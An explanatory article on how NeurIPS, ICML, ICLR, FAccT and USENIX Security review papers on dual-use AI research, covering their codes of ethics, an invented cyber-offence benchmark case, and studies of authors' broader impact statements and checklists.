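# How machine learning conferences review papers on dangerous AI capabilities and attacks

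## What ethics review is and which papers raise dual-use concerns

Ethics review at a machine learning conference assesses the possible harms of a submitted paper separately from its scientific merit. A peer reviewer who suspects an ethical problem can mark an ethics flag on the review form. At some conferences, the flagged paper then goes to ethics reviewers, whom the organisers recruit to assess such concerns.

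Three of the main conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers publish much of the field's leading work there rather than in journals. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*).

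Reviewers flag concerns about consent, privacy, copyright, bias and much else. A paper about an attack or a dangerous AI capability raises a different concern, because its results may help somebody do harm even if its authors treated every research subject and dataset properly.

### How a conference paper is judged

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers describes the review procedure in detail, and the other large conferences follow similar procedures. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, plus references, appendices and a completed paper checklist, which covers reproducibility, ethics and social impact. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities.

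Technical reviewers, the ordinary peer reviewers, then describe the paper's strengths and weaknesses, grade its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. Ethics already affects this score, because the top two are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and a reviewer may give the lowest to a paper with unaddressed ones.

An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers. Before the authors respond, the area chair writes a first meta-review, a short text on what they would have to address for the paper to be accepted. The authors write their response and discuss it with the reviewers and the area chair, who then finish the discussion in private. The area chair recommends accepting or rejecting each paper and goes through the recommendations with a senior area chair, who supervises about ten area chairs. The program chairs,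 who run the process, make the final decisions with the senior area chairs.

Many papers are public long before review ends because their authors post preprints, which are versions put online without waiting for peer review, often on the arXiv server. NeurIPS permits preprints during review and tells reviewers not to look for them. A hazardous paper may have been public for weeks by the time an ethics reviewer opens it. Rejection withholds the conference's endorsement but doesn't take the preprint down.

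### Three kinds of dual-use paper

Dual-use research has results that can be used for both good and harm. Taken literally, this definition covers most of machine learning, since almost any general method has some harmful use. The papers that raise the most concern are those whose results could be used to cause harm with little further work, and they fall into three kinds.

An attack paper shows how to make an AI system fail, leak information or misbehave. The same details that help the system's owner fix the flaw can help an intruder exploit it. The usual remedy is responsible disclosure, in which authors tell the owner about the flaw and allow time for a fix before they publish. Bengio and colleagues listed as a recurring problem in 2021 that authors published attacks on publicly deployed systems without first properly informing the agency concerned.

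A dangerous-capability paper measures or demonstrates an AI system's ability to help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or weapons development. Developers and governments need such measurements to know how dangerous a system is. But there is often no single owner to notify and no flaw to patch, and the details a colleague needs to check the result may also be useful to a malicious reader.

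The third kind is the hazardous release, a paper that may be harmless to read but comes with a dataset or model that others could misuse. Bengio and colleagues gave the example of models that generate realistic text, faces or voices, which could supply fake content for misinformation campaigns. In such cases authors can use controlled release, giving the files only to approved users or under stated conditions.

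A paper can belong to more than one kind. For example, a study of a new way around a chatbot's safeguards, published with working prompts, is both an attack paper and a hazardous release. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. The NeurIPS code of ethics recommends responsible disclosure for security vulnerabilities, and safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. Neither recommendation fits a paper whose finding is itself the hazard.

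The best-known example of such a finding comes from chemistry and appeared in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022), which NeurIPS now lists as further reading in its code. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, to speak about how others might misuse AI in its field. While preparing the talk, the company's researchers found that software meant for discovering medicines could also generate highly toxic molecules, including a nerve agent. They made none of the molecules, so the exercise did not test whether anyone could turn the output into a weapon.

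The case is instructive because it began with ordinary research. The authors had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us" that their work could be misused. A check for consent, privacy or biased data would have found nothing wrong with their everyday work. They recommended discussing the subject at major scientific conferences, requiring impact statements in funding applications, training students better in ethics and setting up a hotline for reporting people who develop toxic molecules for non-therapeutic uses. They also recommended a form of controlled release, in which developers let outsiders use a model through an online interface and share code and data only on request.

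The authors added that machine learning research did not even require anyone to consider misuse. That was too sweeping for 2022, because NeurIPS had been asking people who submitted papers about harmful consequences for two years.

### Where conference ethics review came from

The idea of using peer review for this purpose owes much to members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional society. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computing researchers advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers wrote up treatments without their side effects. The paper proposed that reviewers require a rigorous discussion of "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", backed by citations and perhaps in its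 own section. The copy cited here is dated 2021, but Communications of the ACM dates the text to 2018.

This depends on what counts as "reasonable". Hecht and colleagues suggested, as a starting point, that authors should address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage. That standard works for the harms with which they opened their argument, such as lost privacy, threats to democracy and the effect of automation on jobs, but it works badly for a new dangerous capability that the media has not yet covered. The drug-discovery researchers, for example, could have fully met it without considering nerve agents.

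In their proposal, Hecht and colleagues argued that reviewers should be very critical of grant applications for research likely to do net harm, because taxpayers should not fund work that hurts them. They called finished papers "a trickier problem". They thought conferences should publish these papers even when authors and reviewers agreed that the work would do more harm than good, and that the research community should instead hold the choice of project against the researcher, for instance in hiring and promotion.

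They expected two objections in particular. Some people would say that nobody can predict how a technology will be used, but they replied that researchers already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. Others would worry that researchers would just write boilerplate, and they replied that even a stock paragraph would be better than nothing.

NeurIPS took up the idea in 2020, when its call for papers required every author to include a broader impact statement on the work's ethical aspects and future societal consequences, good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) describe the move as a response to growing awareness of the negative consequences of algorithmic systems. A forum post, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), reproduces a clause from the call that allowed the conference to reject a submission on ethical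 grounds regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) borrows a phrase from the earlier proposal.

Alongside the statement, NeurIPS piloted an ethics review. According to the *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), technical reviewers answered two extra questions, which asked whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact and whether the paper raised ethical concerns. The second answer was not supposed to affect their score. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper went to reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning. The guidelines' examples of ethical concerns were work that reinforces unfair bias and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". A reviewer who kept to those examples would miss most dual-use papers, because their primary purpose is usually to protect people.

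The organisers first announced the pilot in stricter terms than they applied. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) quotes an announcement that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers to be accepted. The program chairs' later account, reprinted in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), describes something closer to consultation. They appointed one ethics advisor and invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy, fairness and transparency. These reviewers saw only the thirteen flagged papers that already had strong technical reviews, apparently to save effort. The technical reviewers, area chairs and program chairs all took part in assessing the four papers that the conference rejected on ethical grounds.

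Conferences in other parts of computer science had done something similar before. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe a 2015 dispute at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. Researchers studying internet censorship had gathered data through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After long debate, the program committee published the paper with a statement of its own ethical reservations at the top.

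That dispute concerned how the researchers had done their work. University review boards, which approve studies on human subjects, also look mainly at direct effects on those people. The NeurIPS requirement extended to later uses of the research by others, which include dual-use concerns. Prunkl and colleagues saw timing as its weakness, because a review board or a funder can change a project before it starts, while conference reviewers see it when the research is complete.

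In 2021 NeurIPS overhauled its ethics review. Authors and critics had asked for more structure because there were no public guidelines on what counted as an ethical problem. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a committee of AI ethicists, legal scholars and machine learning researchers drafted a set. The program chairs also introduced the paper checklist. Ethics reviewers now received every flagged paper, even those with no chance of acceptance on technical grounds, because the organisers had come to see the process as educational and wanted all authors to get the advice.

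NeurIPS released a first draft of a provisional code of ethics in 2022 (NeurIPS, 2022). The conference adopted the code in April 2023 and described it as an initial version that would change with the field (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*).

Other conferences adopted ethics review at about the same time, though some of the exact dates are less clear. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) sponsors several conferences on language technology, including EMNLP and NAACL. Currier (2020), in *AI gatekeepers are taking baby steps toward raising ethical standards*, reposted a Quartz report that EMNLP would begin rejecting papers on ethical grounds that year. In 2021, NAACL's program chairs considered comments from ethics reviewers and accepted seven papers conditionally, according to the conference's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*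 (2021).

Bengio and Raji report that ICLR had taken steps to set ethical expectations by late 2021. ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, cites ICLR's code of ethics as an inspiration for its own code, *Ethics* (2026). ICML also has a research ethics policy, separate from the rules on reviewers' conduct in its *Peer-review Ethics*.

### The sequence at NeurIPS in 2026

Suppose a team submits a paper to NeurIPS on a new attack against a commercial chatbot. The team includes a completed paper checklist with the submission. NeurIPS no longer requires a separate broader impact statement, but it still expects the team to consider negative consequences. Any discussion of these in the main text counts towards the page limit.

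Under the NeurIPS (2026) timetable, technical reviewers read papers between May 29 and June 25. The review form lists eight categories of major concern that call for an ethics reviewer. "Safety and security" is the closest category to dual use, which is not listed by name. The area chair can also flag a paper.

A reviewer who is already certain of a serious problem ticks a different box and raises it with the area chair, without any ethics review. The NeurIPS handbook gives failure to discuss dual-use implications as an example. The reviewers and the area chair then decide whether to ask for a revision or reject the paper. Some dual-use papers will therefore get their only ethical assessment from people the conference chose for their technical knowledge.

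If a reviewer asks for expert advice, ethics reviewers assess the paper in the main period from July 6 to July 20, or in an emergency period that runs until August 13. Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes their task as giving feedback on risks and recommending mitigations. For the chatbot paper, they might ask whether the company knows about the flaw.

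The authors see these comments without the ethics reviewers' names and can answer them. They cannot upload a new version of the paper during the response period, so they can only give explanations or promise changes. If the paper is accepted, they can make those changes in the camera-ready version, which is the final text they submit.

Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, and the decision stays with the people who judge the science. The program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. NeurIPS says that in past cases the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. The conference does not publicly label papers that went through ethics review. If the chatbot paper is accepted, its technical reviews become public, and its authors choose whether to make the ethics review public too.

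## What the written rules forbid and what they only ask authors to consider

The NeurIPS program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, which are set out mainly in the conference's code of ethics. The code contains only two outright bans on hazardous work. Most of its other clauses ask authors to think about a harm, write about it or take some step against it. An author can usually satisfy such a clause by considering a danger and describing it in a paragraph, however dangerous the paper is.

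### Two bans at NeurIPS

The safety clause in the NeurIPS code bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal. Because the test is the authors' purpose, the ban covers very few dual-use papers. The chemists whose software proposed nerve agents would have passed because they wanted to warn people. A team that improved a drone's targeting to spare civilians would also pass, even if the drone became better at killing. The code does not define "weapons system", so it is unclear whether malicious software or a toxic molecule would count.

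The other ban is in the clause on human rights, where NeurIPS prohibits the circulation of research that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. The ban applies regardless of the research's purpose. Taken literally, it would cover most attack papers, since publishing a way into a computer system helps people who break in illegally. NeurIPS cannot mean that, because it tells authors in the same code to follow the owner's disclosure procedure when they expose a security vulnerability, which would be pointless if their papers were banned. The ban must be narrower than its wording, but NeurIPS does not define its limits in the code.

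It is also unclear whose law applies. NeurIPS expects authors to know their regional legal requirements, and asks for more information if they could not comply because of human rights violations. This seems to allow some unlawful research, such as censorship studies in a country that forbids them.

The same clause "strongly discourages" work that someone could use to deny people rights such as privacy, liberty or security, but it doesn't specify what happens if authors submit such work anyway.

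### Duties to consider, communicate and act

The remaining NeurIPS clauses vary in strictness, and the safety clause has the mildest wording even though its stakes are the highest. Authors "should consider" whether their technology could foreseeably injure or kill people, including through misuse. Beyond that, NeurIPS only makes a general request that they communicate the consequences they anticipate.

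On deception and harassment, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether their approach could help somebody commit fraud, impersonate public figures, influence political processes or promote hate speech. Under the stricter security clause, authors should take concrete steps against the risk if an application could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents. But they may either implement a protection or recommend one, so a sentence of advice to future users would arguably be enough.

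NeurIPS lists its rules on release among the measures it "proposes". Its example of a safeguard for high-risk models is a code of conduct that users must accept before getting access. This is a weak safeguard because a malicious user can simply agree. Authors who release data or models should also attach licences that state the intended use and limitations. In the same list, NeurIPS asks authors to supply whatever others need to reproduce the results, but it does not say whether reproducibility or safeguards take priority when the two conflict.

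The code is firmer on other subjects. Authors must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate, respect dataset licences and follow their institution's approval procedures for research on human participants. One likely reason is that reviewers can check these duties against a wage law, a licence or a certificate, but have no comparable document for a new attack technique.

NeurIPS's written rules include severe penalties. The conference can refuse to let authors present the work, revoke a paper's publication status, inform the authors' institutions and share their identities with sister conferences. But these penalties apply only when authors violate a rule, which is hard to do when the rule only requires them to consider something.

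### ICML, ICLR and FAccT

ICML adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code and made them milder. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods or data, discuss those risks, and give reasons for their decisions. ICML strongly encourages authors to propose mitigations where feasible. Authors need not deal comprehensively with risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in unforeseeable or speculative ways.

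This exemption is sensible for work such as a faster training algorithm, which helps good and bad projects alike. But it is also convenient for anyone writing a dual-use paper, because any account of how people might misuse a new capability is partly speculative.

NeurIPS and ICML differ most on weapons. NeurIPS would refuse a paper whose main goal was a deadlier weapon. ICML gives weapons as an example of an application with a direct connection to human rights and, in its own text, asks only that such papers include a thoughtful discussion of the risks. ICML refers readers to the NeurIPS code for a fuller treatment of its categories but does not say whether the NeurIPS bans also apply to ICML papers.

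ICML's most detailed list of prohibitions comes from the EU AI Act, which authors must comply with where it applies. The list includes manipulating people subliminally, predicting crime from personality traits and scraping facial images from the internet, but it has no entry for cyberattacks or weapons.

ICML relies on its separate peer-review policy for penalties. Under that policy, it can sanction people or reject their submissions, and it keeps a list of violators that other conferences and journals may request. The listed grounds for desk rejection (rejection without full review) include breaking the page limit and hiding instructions to language models in a paper, but not hazardous content.

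ICLR uses stronger moral language but tells readers not to treat its code as prescriptive. The code obliges people responsible for unintended harm to undo or mitigate it as far as possible. When harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that it is ethically justified. This rule suits attack research well, since an attack is supposed to damage something, but ICLR offers no test for whether the harm is justified. Researchers should also fully disclose a system's capabilities and problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy it. ICLR intended to review the code every year at first, but the posted version lists its last review as August 2020, before the release of ChatGPT.

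Authors must read ICLR's code of ethics and acknowledge it when they submit. An ethics statement is optional under both the 2026 and 2027 ICLR guides, which list "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications" among the topics it might cover.

ICLR reserves the right to reject work at any point for violating its code of ethics. In November, ICLR (2025) said it had been desk-rejecting papers with hallucinations, meaning false content invented by a language model, and that it treated these as ethics violations. Area chairs can find concrete evidence of a hallucination, but they cannot find the same kind of evidence that somebody will misuse a paper.

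Rejection at ICLR also does little to contain a hazard, because under the 2027 rules ICLR keeps rejected and withdrawn papers public and does not let authors delete them after the submission deadline. Authors who later realise that their paper is dangerous can withdraw it from consideration, but the text stays online under their names. NeurIPS makes rejected papers public only if the authors opt in.

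FAccT (2026), the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, bases its ethical judgements on the ACM's code of ethics. Its guide for reviewers lists concerns that may need expert attention, including security, deception, warfare and "dangerous materials and practices". The last comes closer to chemical and biological hazards than anything in the other three conferences' rules. But the list only tells reviewers what to flag. The program chairs then check whether a flagged concern is real, may bring in additional reviewers for the area, and use the result in their final decision.

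### How computer security differs

The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, regularly publishes papers on attacks and has asked much more of their authors. For its August 2026 symposium, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. By default, authors had to identify everyone the work might affect, including companies and society at large. They had to describe the possible harms of doing the research and of publishing it, state which harms they had not mitigated, and explain why they decided to go ahead. The chairs could desk-reject a paper for an inadequate appendix.

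USENIX also told authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once finished. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR do not raise that possibility with authors. USENIX expected researchers to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they found them, and warned that it might reject papers whose authors had waited without a convincing reason.

USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 strongly encourages the ethics appendix but no longer requires it. The call refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples and does not repeat the rule on disclosure, so it is unclear how strictly reviewers will apply that rule.

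Some differences remain between USENIX and NeurIPS. USENIX asks reviewers to evaluate the ethics of every submission, including its implications, whereas NeurIPS asks them on its review form whether the authors have adequately addressed negative impacts. USENIX also requires authors to explain in every paper how to get its code and data, or why they cannot provide them. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to make material public, but wants reviewers to see the material in confidence if at all possible.

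These are the main provisions for hazardous work at each venue:

| Venue | Outright bans | Duties on authors | Duties on release | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Research mainly meant to make weapons more lethal; work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity | Consider misuse; communicate expected harms; recommend or implement protections against security risks | Safeguards for high-risk models; responsible disclosure | Rejection, revoked publication, notice to institutions and sister conferences |
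| ICML | None of its own; lists practices banned by the EU AI Act | Identify and discuss direct risks; mitigation strongly encouraged | None specific to hazards | Rejection or sanctions under the peer-review policy |
| ICLR | None | Acknowledge the code; mitigate unintended harm; justify intended harm | Disclose capabilities and problems to appropriate parties | Rejection at any point |
| ACL (current rules not checked) | – | – | – | – |
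| FAccT | None in the reviewer guide | Follow the ACM code | None in the reviewer guide | Program chairs may exclude the paper |
| USENIX Security 2027 | None | Ethics appendix strongly encouraged | Explain access to code and data; may withhold for adversarial risk | Rejection on ethical grounds |

### An invented benchmark of cyber-offence skills

An invented submission shows how much these rules leave to judgement. A team has built a benchmark that measures how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks. Each of its 100 tasks gives an agent a copy of a real program with a known flaw, running on an isolated network, and the agent scores a point if it breaks in. The programs' owners have already fixed all the flaws. The team wants to publish the tasks, the scoring code and its own agent, software that lets a commercial language model run commands. The team says it wants to help developers and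 governments track the danger.

At NeurIPS, the weapons ban would not apply, because the team's primary goal is measurement. The ban on facilitating illegal activity might apply, because someone could use the agent to attack a company that never installed the fixes, and the code of ethics does not define how much help to a criminal counts as facilitation. The safety clause clearly applies, but a paragraph on misuse would satisfy it. The security clause might not apply, because it concerns applications that create vulnerabilities, and this agent exploits existing ones.

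The release rules also fit this case poorly. NeurIPS asks for safeguards on high-risk models, but the team is not releasing a model. Its agent is ordinary software that calls someone else's model, yet it may be the most dangerous file in the package. The disclosure rule adds nothing if the owners already know about every flaw. If the agent found a new flaw during testing, the team should follow the owner's disclosure procedure.

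The team would probably submit to the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, where how it labels its main contribution affects what it must release. Under the track's 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS requires code at submission when the main contribution is a reusable tool, such as a benchmarking platform, and tells reviewers to reject papers without it unless the authors give a convincing justification. If the team calls the same work a benchmark design, NeurIPS strongly encourages code but lets the team explain its absence. The guidelines also allow restricted access to datasets in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons, but do not extend this to code.

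The track's guidelines don't require technical reviewers to flag a paper if they feel able to judge an ethical problem and suggest a remedy. A security specialist might therefore handle the problem alone, while a reviewer from another field would send the same paper for ethics review.

ICML would expect the team to discuss the risk of misuse. The exemption for speculative uses should not apply, because the agent's purpose is to attack computers and an unauthorised attack is easy to foresee. Which flag a reviewer would choose is less obvious, because the example for the "Privacy and Security" category concerns personal data and the example for the inappropriate applications category is weapons.

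At ICLR, the team would have to ensure that any intended harm was ethically justified. It could argue that attacks on an isolated copy harm nobody, and ICLR does not say whether harm by later users counts as intended. How the team shared its code would matter more in practice, because code that authors upload as supplementary material becomes public with the paper, even if ICLR rejects the paper. The guide lets authors avoid this by posting a link that only reviewers and area chairs can see.

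USENIX has come closest to considering such a case. In its 2026 guidelines, it mentions program analysis that finds vulnerabilities faster and helps both defenders and adversaries, and it asks researchers to consider both effects when they choose a project and when they publish. Among the papers the symposium had accepted, it also lists one on language models for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Under the 2027 rules, the team could let reviewers examine its agent but withhold it from the public, citing adversarial risk. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the benefits justified publishing the rest.

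### No definition of high risk

The level of danger a benchmark poses should affect what the team has to do, but none of these venues explains how to judge it. NeurIPS refers to models with "a high risk for misuse or dual-use" but does not define the phrase. Dual use is so broad an idea that the phrase could describe almost any capable model.

The rules name few specific hazards. NeurIPS mentions weapons systems and security vulnerabilities, but its only reference to chemical hazards is the drug-discovery article on its reading list. ICML mentions weapons without saying which kinds. FAccT does not explain what it means by dangerous materials. USENIX, a security conference, discusses software vulnerabilities at length but not chemical or biological hazards.

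Severity gets even less attention. ICLR defines harm as "negative consequences", which covers everything from a minor inconvenience to mass death. USENIX reserves its closest ethical scrutiny for a "new and/or substantive risk of harm" and leaves reviewers to decide what qualifies. The nearest thing to a threshold is in ICML's summary of the EU AI Act, where manipulating people and exploiting the vulnerable are banned only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". No venue offers a figure or description that would separate an agent that breaks into 5 of the invented benchmark's 100 programs from one that breaks into 90.

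## What authors write in impact statements and checklists

The conferences do not define a high risk of misuse, so authors are the first to judge how dangerous their own paper is. They record this judgment in an impact statement or a checklist. Most of the evidence on how they do this comes from NeurIPS papers from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It covers social impacts of every kind, with misuse as one theme among many.

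### The questions authors answer

NeurIPS introduced the broader impact statement in 2020. The organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" (quoted by Prunkl and colleagues), but the call for papers was worded more vaguely. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. The call allowed papers to be rejected on ethical grounds, but NeurIPS promised in its FAQ that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement.

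The paper checklist replaced the statement in 2021, partly because authors wanted more freedom over where to discuss impacts. NeurIPS (2021) developed the list with dozens of researchers and borrowed from reproducibility checklists and the standard forms for documenting datasets and models. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" In its guidance, NeurIPS told authors to include harms from misuse, whether intentional or not, and to discuss ways of reducing them, such as restricting access to a model, publishing defences along with attacks and monitoring for misuse. NeurIPS (2022) kept this advice, which suits attack papers much better than the 2020 wording did.

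By 2025, the checklist in the NeurIPS template had separate questions on broader impacts and safeguards. The first was whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. The second was whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators or scraped datasets. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and briefly justify the answer. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers without the checklist. The safeguards question covers only data and models, so a team that publishes only an attack technique can answer "not applicable".

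ICML still used impact statements in 2025 and required one from every author. For work whose consequences are already well established in the field, its template supplied a stock sentence that authors could copy. The sentence says that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that none of its many possible consequences needs highlighting. ICML warned authors that ethics reviewers would see this sentence if somebody later flagged the paper, and a researcher who had submitted a new attack would find it hard to defend.

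ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the ACL's conferences, took much of its checklist from the 2021 NeurIPS version. Starting with EMNLP 2025, it publishes the answers for accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can then compare the answers with the paper itself. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection.

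### The statements of 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. To find authors who had effectively opted out, the researchers read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and treated anything longer as a real attempt. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of papers. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers.

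The shortest statements were two words, "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and examined potential misuse in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical questions, and few academic teams have people to assign to that work.

Misuse got less attention elsewhere. Ashurst and colleagues found the word "privacy" 403 times and "safety" 202 times, but "malicious" only 113 times, so it appeared in at most 6% of statements. That share undercounts discussion of misuse, because authors also wrote of "nefarious" users or described a harmful use without such a label. "Adversarial" appeared 296 times, but this is weak evidence of concern about misuse, since machine learning researchers often use the word when discussing robustness.

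Authors also emphasized benefits more than harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared on average 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, partly because an author who mentions a medical use may imply a benefit without using a positive word.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorted 300 statements from the same conference by theme. One researcher read the statements in random order and discussed the themes with the others, and they stopped when further statements added little. Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, bias in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%. Effects on the media, mostly misinformation, came up in 6%.

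The researchers identified misuse by malicious people as a theme but did not count how often it came up. In one of their examples, a team described the benefits of its work at length, then added that any reinforcement learning method (a way of training a system through rewards) could have military uses and that theirs was "no exception". That caveat applies to thousands of papers, so a reviewer learns almost nothing about this one from it.

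Another paper argued that its method only improved on existing ones and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available. This argument is important for dual-use papers, because a paper that adds nothing to a criminal's abilities does little harm. But it needs evidence, since an improvement can matter a great deal if it makes an attack that was already possible cheaper or easier. One image-generation paper acknowledged that easier access could lower the technical barrier for people who want to make deepfakes.

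Many authors seem to have spent little time on their impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers online, 74% of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three quarters believed that the statement had not affected the decision on their paper. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statement, yet 43% felt confident that theirs was adequate.

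One respondent told Abuhamad and Rheault, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the chance to reflect. Respondents most wanted examples of statements, which 92% said would have helped. The sample was small and self-selected, and Abuhamad and Rheault report no results specifically on misuse.

### What changed when the statement became optional

In 2021, NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but did not reject papers for leaving them out. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. In 2020, 90% of accepted papers had made at least some attempt at one.

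The search could have missed discussions that used other words. Liu and colleagues checked a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match, and none discussed societal impact. That sample is small, but even if a fifth of the 1,566 had contained a discussion, the overall share would still have been below half. Page limits may have contributed to the fall. NeurIPS allowed an extra page in 2021 for the new material, but authors could use it for more experiments instead.

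The researchers then coded a random sample of 231 statements. These results bear most directly on misuse:

| Content of the statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a malicious user | 33 | 14% |
| Warns about use in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose | 41 | 18% |
| Proposes a way to reduce harm | 26 | 11% |
| Reports a measure the authors had already taken | 5 | 2% |
| Claims that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 8% |

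Authors who mentioned malicious users mostly named the same few harms, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. Some named the development of biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues point out that these harms differ greatly in severity. They add that authors who raise the risk of chemical weapons without explaining why the benefits outweigh it give readers reason to doubt the work's value.

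They also read the references to bad actors as a way for authors to suggest that the harm was outside their control. That may be fair for a general training method, which its inventors cannot easily keep from anyone. It is less convincing for an attack paper, because its authors choose what code to release, how much detail to print and whom to warn first.

Authors often left responsibility for risks to somebody else. Some told practitioners to take care without saying how, and some left the problem to future research. Others argued that their paper posed only the risks common to its whole subfield. At least one ethics reviewer accepted this argument, writing that the possible misuse of an improved generative model was not unique to that paper and should not prevent its acceptance. If every reviewer reasoned this way, a field could become steadily more dangerous without reviewers objecting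 to any single paper.

### What authors promised ethics reviewers

Liu and colleagues also read the 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS had made public for 2021 papers. The reviews covered 50 papers, including every accepted paper that had gone through ethics review, but left out 215 rejected ones. The exchanges therefore come mostly from authors whose papers were accepted.

Ethics reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the reviews and removing it in six, including one where the reviewer wanted an example attack taken out. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in 49 reviews and to take steps to reduce harm in 26. One reviewer of a privacy attack thought the authors should ideally have had a defence ready when they revealed the flaw, but would accept a fuller discussion of possible protections, such as differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person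 from a dataset.

Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. In one reply, about a paper on model extraction (reconstructing a private model by querying it), the authors agreed that the dangers were "very real" and promised to discuss them in the final version and propose directions for defences.

This agreement is encouraging, but it required little work from the authors because most requests were for more text. NeurIPS also didn't check the changes before acceptance unless the acceptance was conditional. Otherwise, nobody had to confirm that the authors had made the changes they promised.

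### Arguments for and against requiring statements

Prunkl and colleagues set out the arguments for and against impact statements soon after the 2020 experiment. Their best argument in favour is that researchers understand the technical limits of their own methods and can often foresee applications before outsiders can. Authors who describe a danger while the work is still in the laboratory give other researchers more time to build defences and policymakers more time to respond, which matters because regulation usually lags well behind new technology.

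Writing impact statements may also lead researchers to choose different projects over time, because they have to consider the effects of each paper. A large collection of statements could show where researchers in a field agree about a risk and where they need to investigate further.

Prunkl and colleagues argue that foreseeing social effects is hard even for specialists, and that most computer scientists have no training in it. A poor impact statement can be worse than none if it gives readers a false sense of security. A short compulsory section may also teach authors to treat ethics as an afterthought, and some could come to resent the subject.

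Incentives make these problems worse. Writing the statement takes time away from experiments, which matter more for acceptance. Authors also have reason to pick small risks that don't threaten the project, and companies may want their employees to play down dangers that could harm sales or create legal liability. This matters especially for dual-use work, because the authors who know a commercial system's weaknesses best may work for the company that owns it.

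Prunkl and colleagues draw on an earlier experiment in Britain. A research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health, social or ethical risks. Very few discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

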